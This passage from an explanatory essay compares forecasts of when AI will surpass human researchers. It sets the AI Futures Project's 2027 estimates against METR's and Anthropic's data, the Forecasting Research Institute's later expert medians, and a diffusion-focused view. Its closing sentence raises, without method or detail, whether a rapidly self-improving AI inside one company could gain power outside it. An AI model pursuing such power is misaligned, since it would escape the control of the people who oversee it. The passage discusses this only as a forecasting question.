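Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

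They estimated the date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in models' research judgment gave the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate of the current pace, the median date was February 2027.

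The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. If the true speed-up from AI is nearer 1.3 than 1.7, several of the dates would become later together. The forecasts have also changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for an easier milestone, fully automated programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said in August that little had changed. METR's report came less than three months later and implied a speed-up that had less than a 4 percent chance under even the forecasters' most aggressive model. They were right to revise a model that had failed so badly, but one surprise can't show that the revised model is correct.

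The Forecasting Research Institute reported much more cautious views in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

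Part of the gap comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The wording also matters, because the date depends on the last occupation AI masters. If AI had a 95 percent chance of mastering each of 100 occupations by 2030, and the chances were independent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of mastering them all. Real occupations overlap, so the effect would be smaller. Lifland and colleagues also set a demanding standard.

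The remaining difference of about twenty years seems to come mostly from whether forecasters expect the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project expects it, while forecasters who doubt it extend a slower trend or allow more time for unexpected obstacles. METR's report is evidence for the loop, and Epoch's experiment is evidence that one part of it is still missing.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project about how quickly AI's effects will arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and might automate AI research, but they expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits both the mathematical proof and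 the failures at Epoch's office work.

Their view therefore allows for very capable AI arriving early. A hospital that bought a superhuman diagnostic system tomorrow would still have to settle who is liable for its mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade its patients. Such delays are a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the models do. This reasoning applies less to an AI company that automates its own research, because it already has the computers, owns the results and needs few outsiders to cooperate. The time people would have to respond depends largely on whether AI that improved rapidly inside one company would still need the rest of society's help to gain power outside it.
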